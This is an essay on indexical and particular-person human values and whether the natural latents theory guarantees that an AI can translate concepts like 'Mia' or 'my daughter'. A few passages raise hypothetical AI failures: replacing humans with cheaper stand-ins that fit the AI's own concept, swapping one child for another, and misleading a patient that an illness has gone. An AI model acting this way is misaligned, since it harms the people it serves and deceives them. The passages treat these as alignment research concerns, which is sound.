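# Indexical and agent-relative references in human values, and whether natural latents can capture them

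## Values about particular people and the problem of translating them

Some human values concern general kinds, such as children, forests or happiness. Others concern one individual, such as a particular child. Still others depend on who holds them, such as the wish that "my daughter" be well. Philosophers of language call words like "I", "my", "here" and "now" indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. A value is agent-relative when its statement refers back to its holder, so that it gives different people different aims. For example, two parents who each say "I want my child to win" about the same race want different outcomes.

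Values about particular people raise a translation problem whenever one mind has to represent what another cares about. The two minds may divide up the world differently, so a concept one relies on may have no counterpart in the other. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed the theory of natural latents, a mathematical account of when a counterpart must exist. Their usual examples are general, such as the temperature of a gas or the category of dogs. Whether the theory also covers one named person, or "me", is a further question.

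Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours, and each has a five-year-old daughter. Ana's daughter is Mia, and Ben's is Zoe. An AI system that has learned its own concepts from its own data has to represent what Ana cares about well enough to act on it. Ana wants children to be safe. She also wants Mia to be safe, and she would not accept another child's safety in exchange.

### Models, observables and latent variables

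A world model is whatever a mind uses to predict what it will meet next. Wentworth and Lorell treat it as a probability distribution over a large set of variables. Some of these are observables, whose values the agent can receive as data. For Ana, these are the light that reaches her eyes and the sound that reaches her ears. For the AI system, they might be camera pixels or text. The rest are latent variables, which the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain the observables. The textbook example from statistics is intelligence, a single hidden variable that explains why scores on many different tests rise and fall together. An agent's ontology is the whole set of variables and concepts it uses to model the world.

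Ordinary objects are latent variables too, though this is less obvious because people can see them. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) gives the example of a toddler who infers a ball from patches of colour and some pressure on her hand. She infers both "balls in general" and "this ball in particular" this way, and both are far more compressed than the data behind them. By the same reasoning, Mia is a latent variable in Ana's model, although Ana sees her every morning. Ana hears a voice from the kitchen and feels a weight in her arms, and "Mia" is the variable that explains why these go together.

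Agents have practical reasons to build models this way. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) note in *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* that seeing a bird fly past the window gives an observer no information about the price of petrol, and they expect realistic agents to save effort by routing most interactions between variables through latents. For example, if five symptoms all correlate with one another, a model needs ten links to connect every pair directly, but only five to connect each symptom to a single hidden cause.

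Two agents can make the same predictions using different latents. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), two agents, Alice and Bob, give roughly the same odds on anything they can both check. Alice explains a run of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob explains them with a large neural network, but no bet on the numbers would reveal the difference. Ana and the AI system could likewise agree on every forecast about the village, including which doors will open at eight and how many small coats will come out, even if the system has no single variable that corresponds to Mia.

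### The pointers problem

This matters for values because, according to *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), they are mostly about latent variables. Wentworth models a person as a textbook decision-maker, who has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in the model. His key assumption is that the inputs to the utility function u are mostly latent, since people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about photon counts. He also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its environment. This simplification is harmless for his purposes, but it leaves out where in the world the agent is, which "my" and "here" depend on.

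Ana cares about how things are, not about her own estimate of them. A forged message that Mia has arrived at school would make Ana more confident that Mia is safe but give her nothing she wants. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the things Ana cares about are items in her model. They cannot be complete physical states of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. If "Mia is actually safe" is to mean more than "Ana's model puts a high probability on Mia's safety", something must connect the variable in the model to a thing outside it. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because the latent variables in a person's model feel to that person like pointers to real things. The problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the first agent's model,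 and to say what "correspond" means.

Asking Ana to rate outcomes does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person does not rank a world lower for a genocide that the pictures leave out, but does rank a world lower if news photographs show mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. Watching Ana's behaviour does not solve the problem either, because her choices depend only on her estimates and reveal nothing about her concern for people whom those choices never affect. One of Wentworth's examples concerns a particular individual. Someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and this value makes sense even if its holder never finds out whether it is satisfied.

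Some values refer to things that do not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy in fact, not only in that person's opinion. There are no ghosts, so an assistant cannot make them happy. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, observes that the absence of ghosts does little harm by itself, because nobody is left unhappy. The problem becomes serious when many other values depend on the ghosts. Demski describes someone whose reasons for being honest, working diligently and not murdering relatives all depend on keeping dead ancestors content. On learning the truth, this person might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop everything that the ghosts had justified, or reconsider the values one at a time. The person does not yet trust any of these reactions, and could not choose among them just by learning more about the physical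 world.

Demski's other example, depression, involves no error about what exists. People speak of depression as one hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of states that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of those states might have no variable for "depression", but would still have to help a patient who wants less of it. It could do badly by persuading the patient that the depression has gone, or by using the patient's cruder model and treating the illness less well than it could. Demski suggests that the AI's estimates should track the condition by the patient's own standards for what counts as tracking it, much as the patient might trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgement above their own. He resists the idea that the AI should simply adopt the best available translation, since that translation may still be poor, and the AI should then recognise the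 failure.

Mia exists, unlike ghosts, and is one thing, unlike depression. The risk in her case is that the AI system has an excellent model of the village but either no variable that singles her out or several candidates for that variable.

Wentworth's example of a concept that succeeds in referring is "tree". He argues that trees are a pattern that occurs in many places, and that even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. This argument depends on there being many similar instances, so it works well for "child" but not, in the same form, for Mia, because there is only one of her. If other minds have reason to form a concept of Mia, it must come from some other regularity, perhaps that what one sees of her today helps to predict what one will see of her tomorrow.

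### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's general reason for optimism about translation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has three parts. First, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away from it. A gear has an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of minds will learn and use approximately the same ones. If all this is true, a capable AI will already have variables for most of the things people value.

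The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they had already picked out the likely referents, and that researchers can often merge separate neural networks. However, *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes that most results show some convergence, some of the time, between models with similar tasks, and that it is unclear how far the pattern extends. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold but says more work remains, including the open question of how minds represent the information that these latents carry.

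In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, to this hypothesis. If it fails badly, no faithful translation of human concepts fits inside an advanced AI, so the AI cannot reliably follow instructions because it cannot represent what the words mean. Even an AI with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own notion of "human", and might replace people with something that met that notion but took fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in that case. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts translate, and technical approaches to alignment that would otherwise be ruled out remain available. He expects it to hold, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10–20%.

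The hypothesis does not address a similar replacement that an AI system could make. The system could share Ana's concept of "child" exactly and still replace Mia with another healthy five-year-old without registering any loss.

In his reply beneath the post, Yudkowsky takes a more graded position than the one Wentworth ascribes to him. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts related to action, and least on concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand", which may mean nothing to a mind that does not experience effort. "My daughter" poses a different kind of difficulty. Ana and Ben have the same sort of brain, speak the same language and live on the same street. Their concepts have converged about as far as those of any two minds, but "my daughter" still refers to a different girl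 for each of them.

### Three kinds of value and the question they raise

Ana's values about children therefore fall into three groups. The easiest way to tell them apart is to imagine that Ben holds values worded exactly like hers.

| Ana's value | What it is about | What Ben wants if he holds it in the same words |
|---|---|---|
| "Children should be safe" | a kind | the same as Ana |
| "Mia should be safe" | a particular | the same as Ana, although Mia is not his child |
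| "My daughter should be safe" | whoever is the holder's daughter | that Zoe should be safe |

For most of Ana's life, the second and third values lead to the same actions, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other. They lead to different actions when someone else holds them. They would also do so if Ana learned that the hospital had exchanged two babies and that Mia was not her biological child. She might go on caring for Mia exactly as before and also begin to worry about her biological daughter, whom she had never met.

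Writers on natural latents have begun to notice the difference between the first and second rows. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) calls for more care in distinguishing a category from an instance, and pairs "dogs in general" with one dog, Fido, and the category of balls with one ball, Bluey. A commenter on *The Plan* objects that the early work lumped single objects together with clusters such as "tree", a distinction that students of formal semantics learn at the start. Other writing addresses the third row. Jessica Taylor (2021), in *Selfishness, Preference Falsification, and AI Alignment*, observes that "my values" is an indexical phrase. *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* argues that an AI which learns values from people must determine whether a concern is about a particular thing, about whatever fits a description, or about the person who holds it, as such.

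Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Ana's latent variable meets certain conditions over observables on which she and the AI system agree, then it is a function of whatever latent the system uses to explain those same observables, or Λ(Ana) = f(Λ(AI)). Suppose that "child" meets these conditions, so that such a function exists for it.

It does not follow that a translation exists for "Mia". If Mia is safe at home while Zoe has wandered onto the road, and the two girls then swap places, every general truth about children stays the same, and so does the number of children in danger, but the world no longer satisfies Ana's second value. A variable that holds only what is true of children in general is the same before and after the swap, so no function of that variable alone can return Mia's condition. The system needs a variable for Mia, and we have to check separately whether the theorem guarantees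 a translation for it.

Translating "my daughter" requires more than translating "Mia" and "Zoe". Suppose the system has a variable for each girl and translates both names perfectly. "My daughter" then corresponds to Mia's variable when the value is Ana's and to Zoe's when it is Ben's, so the translation must also specify whose value it is. The theorem's premise of agreement on observables also needs care here, because Ana and Ben see different things from their kitchens.

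Translation can still work without a guarantee. People in the village identify Mia to one another every day by naming her or pointing at her, and they know which girl Ben means by "my daughter" because they know Ben is talking. It is still unclear whether the theorem's conditions already cover these ways of identifying her, or whether a name, a gesture and the speaker's identity supply information that the theorem leaves out.

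## Natural latents and what their theorem guarantees

A natural latent over two pieces of data is a variable that holds all the information the two have in common and nothing else. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates the idea with a mixture of sunflowers and tulips. The sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red, so a plant's height is a good guide to its colour. Species accounts for all of this connection, because among the sunflowers alone, height doesn't help predict colour. Either measurement alone is also enough to identify the species.

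Wentworth and Lorell prove that translation is guaranteed for latents of this sort and no others. Their two agents are again called Alice and Bob, and Alice does not know which latent Bob uses. In the village, Ana corresponds to Alice and the AI system to Bob.

### Mediation and redundancy

Write X₁ and X₂ for the two observables and Λ for the latent. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

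P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are the standard example. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the later rolls from the earlier ones.

Redundancy requires each observable to determine the latent by itself. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

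Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle's frame is enough to tell its colour.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so both have approximate versions with an error ε, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. For redundancy, the condition becomes H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for each j, where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xⱼ. For mediation, it becomes

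D_KL( P[Λ, X₁, X₂] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ] ) ≤ ε

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Here it compares the agent's actual distribution with one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. With two observables it equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known.

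### The simplest exact case

Suppose the village has two newspapers that print the same weather forecast, S. Each fills the rest of its pages with its own stories, N₁ and N₂, which are unrelated to the forecast and to each other. The observables are the two papers, X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂).

The forecast S is redundant because a reader of either paper can find it by ignoring the stories. It also mediates, because once S has a fixed value s, only the stories remain uncertain, and they are independent. So P[X₁, X₂ | S = s] = P[N₁] · P[N₂], which equals P[X₁ | S = s] · P[X₂ | S = s], as mediation requires. S is therefore an exact natural latent.

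Other candidates fail. If the forecast and each set of stories contain 100 bits of information, the errors are as follows.

| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty after reading the first paper | Uncertainty after reading the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole first paper, (S, N₁) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The forecast, S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A constant is trivial to recover from either newspaper but explains none of what they share. The whole first newspaper explains all of it, but includes stories that aren't in the second.

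Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, which is a pair of functions with f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case. In the example, the constraint is that the forecasts match. Such a constraint gives some combinations of observables zero probability, and Wentworth and Lorell stress that the exact case depends heavily on these zeros. If misprints could put any forecast in one paper alongside any forecast in the other, only a constant would satisfy redundancy exactly. The forecast would still be a very good approximate natural latent as long as misprints were rare.

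Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main example of an approximate natural latent. Suppose a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is divided into chunks, each small compared with the container but holding a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Mediation nearly holds too, because molecular motion is chaotic, which makes the detailed states of chunks some distance apart nearly independent given the temperature. Each chunk needs many molecules because a single molecule's speed gives little information about the temperature. Likewise, one roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each.

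Many sets of data have no interesting natural latent. When one exists, it is specific to that data. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* notes that if someone painted every tulip in the world blue, the latent that sorts the flowers would have to change.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Both main results depend on Theorem 1 of the paper. If a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. This is because Λ carries all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Both contain the information about Λ′, so Λ must contain it too.

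The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Redundancy makes these two quantities always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if each has one possible value. So Λ′ has one possible value for each value of Λ, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

In the approximate case, the errors add up:

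H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell derive this with a calculus of diagrams, but it also follows in a few lines from standard identities of information theory. Given Λ, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is the sum of what X₁ would resolve and what would remain after seeing X₁. The part that would remain is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The part that X₁ would resolve is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂ when Λ is known, plus H(Λ′ | X₂), which is small because X₂ almost determines Λ′.

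In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The bias mediates between them exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the first batch determines it and the second batch almost always has the same median.

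On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median remain after seeing the second batch. As a rough check, a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and one bit of doubt in 6% of cases averages 0.06 bits. If we use the larger redundancy error for both batches, then by the theorem the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Using each batch's own redundancy error tightens this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch's error is zero.

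The median is not a natural latent, however, because it fails mediation. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, the bias could still be anywhere from about one half to one, so the exact count in the first batch would help her predict the second. A finer summary, such as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth, mediates better but is harder to recover with certainty from each batch.

### What "the same up to isomorphism" preserves

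A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so Theorem 1 applies to it in both roles. Every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. In the newspaper example, anything that explains the agreement between the papers must include the forecast, and anything a reader could learn from either paper alone, such as whether rain is due, must be part of the forecast.

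If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other. The two latents are isomorphic, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each value of Alice's latent corresponds to exactly one value of Bob's, with the same probability and the same implications for the data, so the two agents agree on which situations count as alike.

Isomorphism does not preserve names, scales or distances. Bob could store temperature as arbitrary codes in which 20 and 21 degrees are as far apart as 20 and 90. It also does not preserve how much anyone cares. If Ana's preferences depend on her latent through a utility function u, then u(f(Λ^B)) expresses the same preferences in terms of the AI system's latent Λ^B, but being able to represent those preferences gives the system no reason to share them.

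Approximate isomorphism is weaker in a way that matters for values, because its error is an average over all cases. An error of 0.12 bits means that the best guess at one latent from the other is right at least 94% of the time. But if Mia is in danger one day in a thousand, a yes-or-no variable for whether she is in danger has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so a translation could miss every one of those days and still stay within the 0.12-bit bound.

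### Guaranteed translation

Theorem 2 applies this to Alice and Bob. Suppose they assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between them. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

One direction follows from Theorem 1. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's determines hers.

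For the other direction, suppose that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could possibly use. Bob could always use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, looking at it again can't help him predict X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together these are the redundancy condition, and since her latent mediates by assumption, it is natural. In the newspaper example, if Alice takes the whole first paper as her latent, she has no guarantee that it is a function of Bob's, because Bob might know only the second paper. The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is also necessary. Without it, she could choose a constant, which is a function of any latent but carries no information.

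The guarantee covers every Bob who meets the premises. If Alice's latent is not natural, some of these Bobs will be unable to translate it, but the one she meets may be able to.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the function is easy to find or compute. A system that stored X₁ in full would satisfy the theorem, although nothing inside that system would look like Alice's concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to form a separate variable for the natural latent, because it is the most compact way to carry information from one observable to the other, but this is an intuition they do not prove. They add that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

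Redundancy is also hard to satisfy, because two separate observables must each reveal the latent. None of the available data reveals whether the person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, so the theorem offers no guarantee for that latent over that data.

### Latents that contain noise

In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition, which required only that leaving out any one observable should lose no information about the latent. A variable that combines the newspaper forecast with the result of a coin flip that neither paper mentions would meet this condition, because neither paper gives any information about the coin that could be lost by leaving it out. But no other agent could recover the coin flip. The draft's theorem could therefore guarantee only that Bob's latent contains all the information Alice's has about the data. It also needed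 the extra premise that the two latents are independent given the observables, because agreement about the papers doesn't determine how Alice's coin is related to anything in Bob's model.

Latents that meet this weaker condition are called stochastic, and those that each observable determines are called deterministic. The September 2025 paper uses deterministic latents, which removes both the noise and the extra premise, but fewer variables qualify. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) describes a coin with its exact bias printed on a label. Two batches of 200 tosses give equally good estimates of the bias, so the label is approximately a stochastic natural latent. It is not a deterministic one, because neither batch determines every digit on the label.

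Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too. They offered a bounty for a proof, then announced their own in August 2025, with errors that grew by a factor of 9. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe trying to improve that factor and, after about 20 hours, finding a fatal flaw in the proof. The error introduced by one step had no upper limit in some cases. Their numerical searches still favoured the conjecture, since the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

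*Redux* (Lorell, 2026) settled the question with a proof produced with the help of AI models and verified by the proof checker Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Commenters on the post then reduced the constant to 698 and later to 96, and extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. They also showed that the constant for two observables cannot be lower than 1.948.

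The constant's size matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 allows the deterministic one an error of 0.96 bits, whereas a constant of 2 would allow only 0.02. The discussion also ruled out a stronger version of the theorem, in which the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Under that requirement, there is no limit on how much worse its redundancy can be. Lorell still wants a simpler proof, ideally one that shows how to construct the deterministic latent.

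### Several layers of shared information

Natural latents put everything the observables share into a single variable. Often it is more useful to separate what all of them share from what only some of them share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation does this by allowing a separate latent for each subset of the observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives the example of 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which fall into two groups. A good model has one latent for the centre of each cluster, which is relevant only to the points in that cluster, and one for the centre of each group.

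Condensation scores a model on every subset of the observables by comparing the total entropy of the latents that bear on the subset with the entropy of the subset. If two agents' models both achieve the best possible score on every subset, then each latent in one model, together with all the latents that cover a larger set including its own, determines the corresponding bundle of latents in the other. The agreement between two natural latents is the special case in which one latent is shared by all the observables and no other latents are shared. Photographs of children seem to require the more general version, since two photographs of Mia share something in addition to what all photographs of children share.

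### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 2 has three premises:

- Both agents assign the same probabilities to the observables: P[X₁, X₂ | M^A] = P[X₁, X₂ | M^B], where M^A and M^B are their models.
- Both agents divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ under that agent's own model.

Alice and Bob need to agree only on the probabilities over X₁ and X₂, and can disagree about everything else they observe. But X₁ must be the same variable for both of them, and it is not obvious that it is when they receive different data.

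In the exact case, Alice and Bob need the agreement only at the start. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's still holds as they learn more about X₁ and X₂, even if Bob learns more than Alice. Ana could ask the AI system for the value of its latent and apply the function to find the value of her own, without looking at the data.

Unless Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way, their natural latents may have no information in common, even if they have the same data and assign it the same probabilities. Suppose one camera faces the school and another faces the bakery, and each takes a picture in the morning and another in the evening. Each picture shows only the colour of the building, which stays the same all day, and the weather, which is the same at both places but can change between morning and evening. The two colours and the two spells of weather are all independent. If Alice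 divides the four pictures by time, with the morning pair as X₁ and the evening pair as X₂, her natural latent is the colours of the two buildings. If Bob divides them by place, his natural latent is the weather in the morning and in the evening.

Mediation depends on what each agent believes. Bob's latent has to make X₁ and X₂ independent under Bob's own model, whatever the physical facts are. But it has to account for the whole connection between them, because any part it leaves unexplained may be the part that Alice's latent captures.

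### When agreement is only approximate

The proofs allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not, in general, for errors in the agents' agreement on the observables, as Wentworth and Lorell have acknowledged in discussing the paper. Part of the difficulty is that entropy can be sensitive to small changes in probability when a variable has very many possible values. The need for agreement is a serious limitation for translation between people and AI systems, because a capable system will usually predict at least some things better than people do.

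*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) presents an alternative that replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that looks for the shortest program able to reproduce its data. In the paper's story, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. To check, the bartender points to a drawing on the menu, and the customer gets the right drink. The puzzle is how the two can agree on a type of drink after so few examples.

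The data are now strings x₁, …, xₙ, one for each drink. A candidate latent is another string, Λ. A program reproduces each drink's data from Λ and a separate noise string for that drink. Λ mediates if Λ and all the noise strings together are about as short as the shortest description of the whole collection. Λ is redundant if, for each drink, Λ and that drink's noise string together are about as short as the shortest description of that drink's data. As before, any mediator determines any redundant string, meaning that a short program can compute the redundant string from the mediator. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, short programs can translate each string into the other.

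The method uses no probabilities, so the customer and the bartender don't need to agree on them. However, it relies on the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general. It also replaces agreement about predictions with another strong assumption, that the customer and the bartender observe the same strings, already divided into the same individual drinks. The post calls this its "most egregious simplification". In a real bar, they see each glass from opposite sides of the counter.

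## Three ways a desire can fix what it is about

The customer and the bartender only had to agree on a type of drink. Ana's wishes about Mia have to pick out one particular girl, which a wish can do in more than one way. A desire can be about whatever fits a description (de dicto), about a given person or thing (de re), or about oneself as oneself (de se).

Suppose the village is about to hold a singing contest when the hospital writes to Ana that it may have swapped two babies five years ago. She no longer knows whether she gave birth to Mia or Zoe, and she now uses "my daughter" to mean whichever girl it was. She wants the best singer in the village to win, she wants Mia to win, and she wants her daughter to win. In fact, Leo, the baker's son, is the best singer, and Ana gave birth to Zoe. Only one child can win, so only one of her wishes can come true.

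| Winner | "The best singer in the village should win" | "Mia should win" | "My daughter should win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | yes | no | no |
| Mia | no | yes | no |
| Zoe | no | no | yes |

Possible worlds allow exact definitions. A possible world is one complete way things could have gone, and a centred world is a possible world w with a marked time t and a marked individual i in it. Each desire corresponds to the set of cases in which Ana gets what she wants:

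- De dicto: all worlds w in which whoever sings best in w wins.
- De re: all worlds w in which Mia wins, however well she sings there.
- De se: all centred worlds (w, t, i) in which a daughter of i wins the contest at t.

In the de dicto case, the child who has to win varies from world to world, while in the de re case it is always Mia. The de se condition can hold or fail within a single world, depending on who is at the centre. If the hospital swapped Ana's and Ben's babies and Zoe wins, the condition holds with Ana at the centre but not with Ben.

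Everyday sentences often hide these differences. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, observes that when he hears the patter of little feet at home, he expects his cat Bruce, but in another house he might expect a cat without expecting any particular one. "Ana wants the best singer to win" is similarly ambiguous. It could also describe someone who wants Leo to win and would still want that if he lost his voice. Before the letter came, Ana could have used "my daughter" just to refer to Mia.

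### Names and descriptions

The de re definition assumes that "Mia" stands for the same girl in every world. Bertrand Russell, writing in the early twentieth century, thought that ordinary names were short for descriptions. He analysed "the F is G" as the claim that exactly one thing is F and that it is G:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

No particular individual appears in this formula. If "Mia" is short for "the youngest pupil at the village school", then "Mia should win" is a de dicto desire after all, and Ana's attachment to Mia is an attachment to whoever has certain qualities. Russell's account has the advantage of explaining how a name can be meaningful even when it refers to nothing, and how someone can learn something by discovering that two names refer to the same person.

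Saul Kripke argued against it in lectures he gave in 1970 and later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Applied to Mia, his modal argument goes as follows:

1. If "Mia" means "the youngest pupil at the village school", then in every possible world where Mia exists, she is the youngest pupil at the village school.
2. In some possible worlds Mia exists but is not the youngest pupil there, for instance because her family moved away when she was a baby.
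3. Therefore "Mia" does not mean "the youngest pupil at the village school".

The same argument works against nearly any description the villagers would give of her. Kripke concluded that names are rigid designators, meaning they pick out the same individual in every world where that individual exists. "The youngest pupil" is not rigid, because different children are the youngest in different worlds.

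A defender of descriptions can reply by making the description rigid too. "The child who is actually the youngest pupil" picks out, in any world, the child who holds that place in this one. But the reply doesn't help with Kripke's argument from error, which concerns who fits the description in the actual world:

1. If a name refers to whoever fits the description its user has in mind, then a user whose description fits someone else is referring to that other person.
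2. Before the letter came, Ana thought of Mia as "the girl I gave birth to", and this description fits Zoe.
3. When Ana said "Mia has a cold", she was talking about Mia, and Zoe's health had no bearing on whether she was right.
4. Therefore a name does not always refer to whoever fits the description its user has in mind.

Ana could use other descriptions, such as "the girl who sleeps down the hall", but the people in Kripke's example have only one. Many people know of Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If a man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it, these people would have a false belief about Gödel, and it would be odd to say they had a true belief about Schmidt.

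Kripke proposed instead that a name refers through a causal chain of use. Someone gives a baby a name, and other people pick it up, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. A cousin abroad who has every fact about Mia wrong can still refer to her because the cousin's use of the name goes back to her. Kripke offered this as a better picture than Russell's, not as a complete theory. Gareth Evans later pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. It came to name the island because Marco Polo, who meant to follow local usage, misunderstood what he had heard. So the chain of use can't be all that determines what a name refers to. Which thing speakers now get their information from also seems to matter.

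Information is central to Lewis's account of de re belief. He holds that a person can have beliefs about a particular individual by being acquainted with them, meaning that the person's states depend causally on the individual's, extensively and in a way suited to carrying reliable information. People are acquainted in this sense with their friends, authors they have read, and the driver of the car ahead. The information may turn out to be wrong. Causal influence alone is not enough. A stranger may have repeatedly given Lewis germs and caused the traffic jams that made him late, without Lewis being able to think about that stranger in particular. Believing that the shortest spy is a spy also does not give anyone a belief about a particular spy.

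Like Russell's account, this one uses descriptions. According to Lewis, someone who believes that Hume was noble probably ascribes nobility to "the one I have heard of under the name of 'Hume'". This description survives the argument from error because it includes the causal chain. It also contains the word "I". On this view, Ana's concern for Mia depends both on how Ana thinks of her own situation and on the fact that Mia is the girl she has been seeing and hearing about. Two mothers could have exactly similar thoughts but care about different girls, because different girls caused those thoughts. A translation that preserved everything in Ana's head but left out these causal links would not settle which girl she cares about.

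### The rule for "I" and the person it picks out

A name normally refers to the same thing whoever uses it, but what "I" refers to changes with the speaker, even though its meaning stays the same. In *Demonstratives*, David Kaplan called what stays the same "character" and what changes "content". An expression's character is the rule that competent speakers know, which can be treated as a function from contexts to contents. Its content is what it contributes to the claim a speaker makes on a particular occasion. As John Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, the rule for "I" is that it designates the person who utters it, so when Ana uses it, the content is Ana.

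If Ana and Ben each say "I am tired", their words have the same character but different contents. If Ben instead tells Ana "You are tired", his words differ from hers in character but have the same content, so Ana and Ben are either both right or both wrong.

The rule picks out the person but is not part of the claim. When Ana says "I might have kept quiet", she means that Ana might have kept quiet, not that she might have been a speaker who wasn't speaking. Kaplan's best-known example is "I am here now", which is true whenever someone says it in the ordinary way. But it isn't a necessary truth when Ana says it, because she could have been somewhere else.

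"My daughter" combines an indexical with a description. Its character is "the daughter of the speaker", which becomes "the daughter of Ana" when Ana says it. Someone can know this and still not know which girl the phrase refers to, as Ana discovered when she read the letter.

### Perry's shopper

Perry argued that "my" is more than a convenience, even if "my daughter" amounts to "the daughter of Ana" whenever Ana says it. His example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) is a time he followed a trail of sugar round a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he rearranged the torn sack in his own cart.

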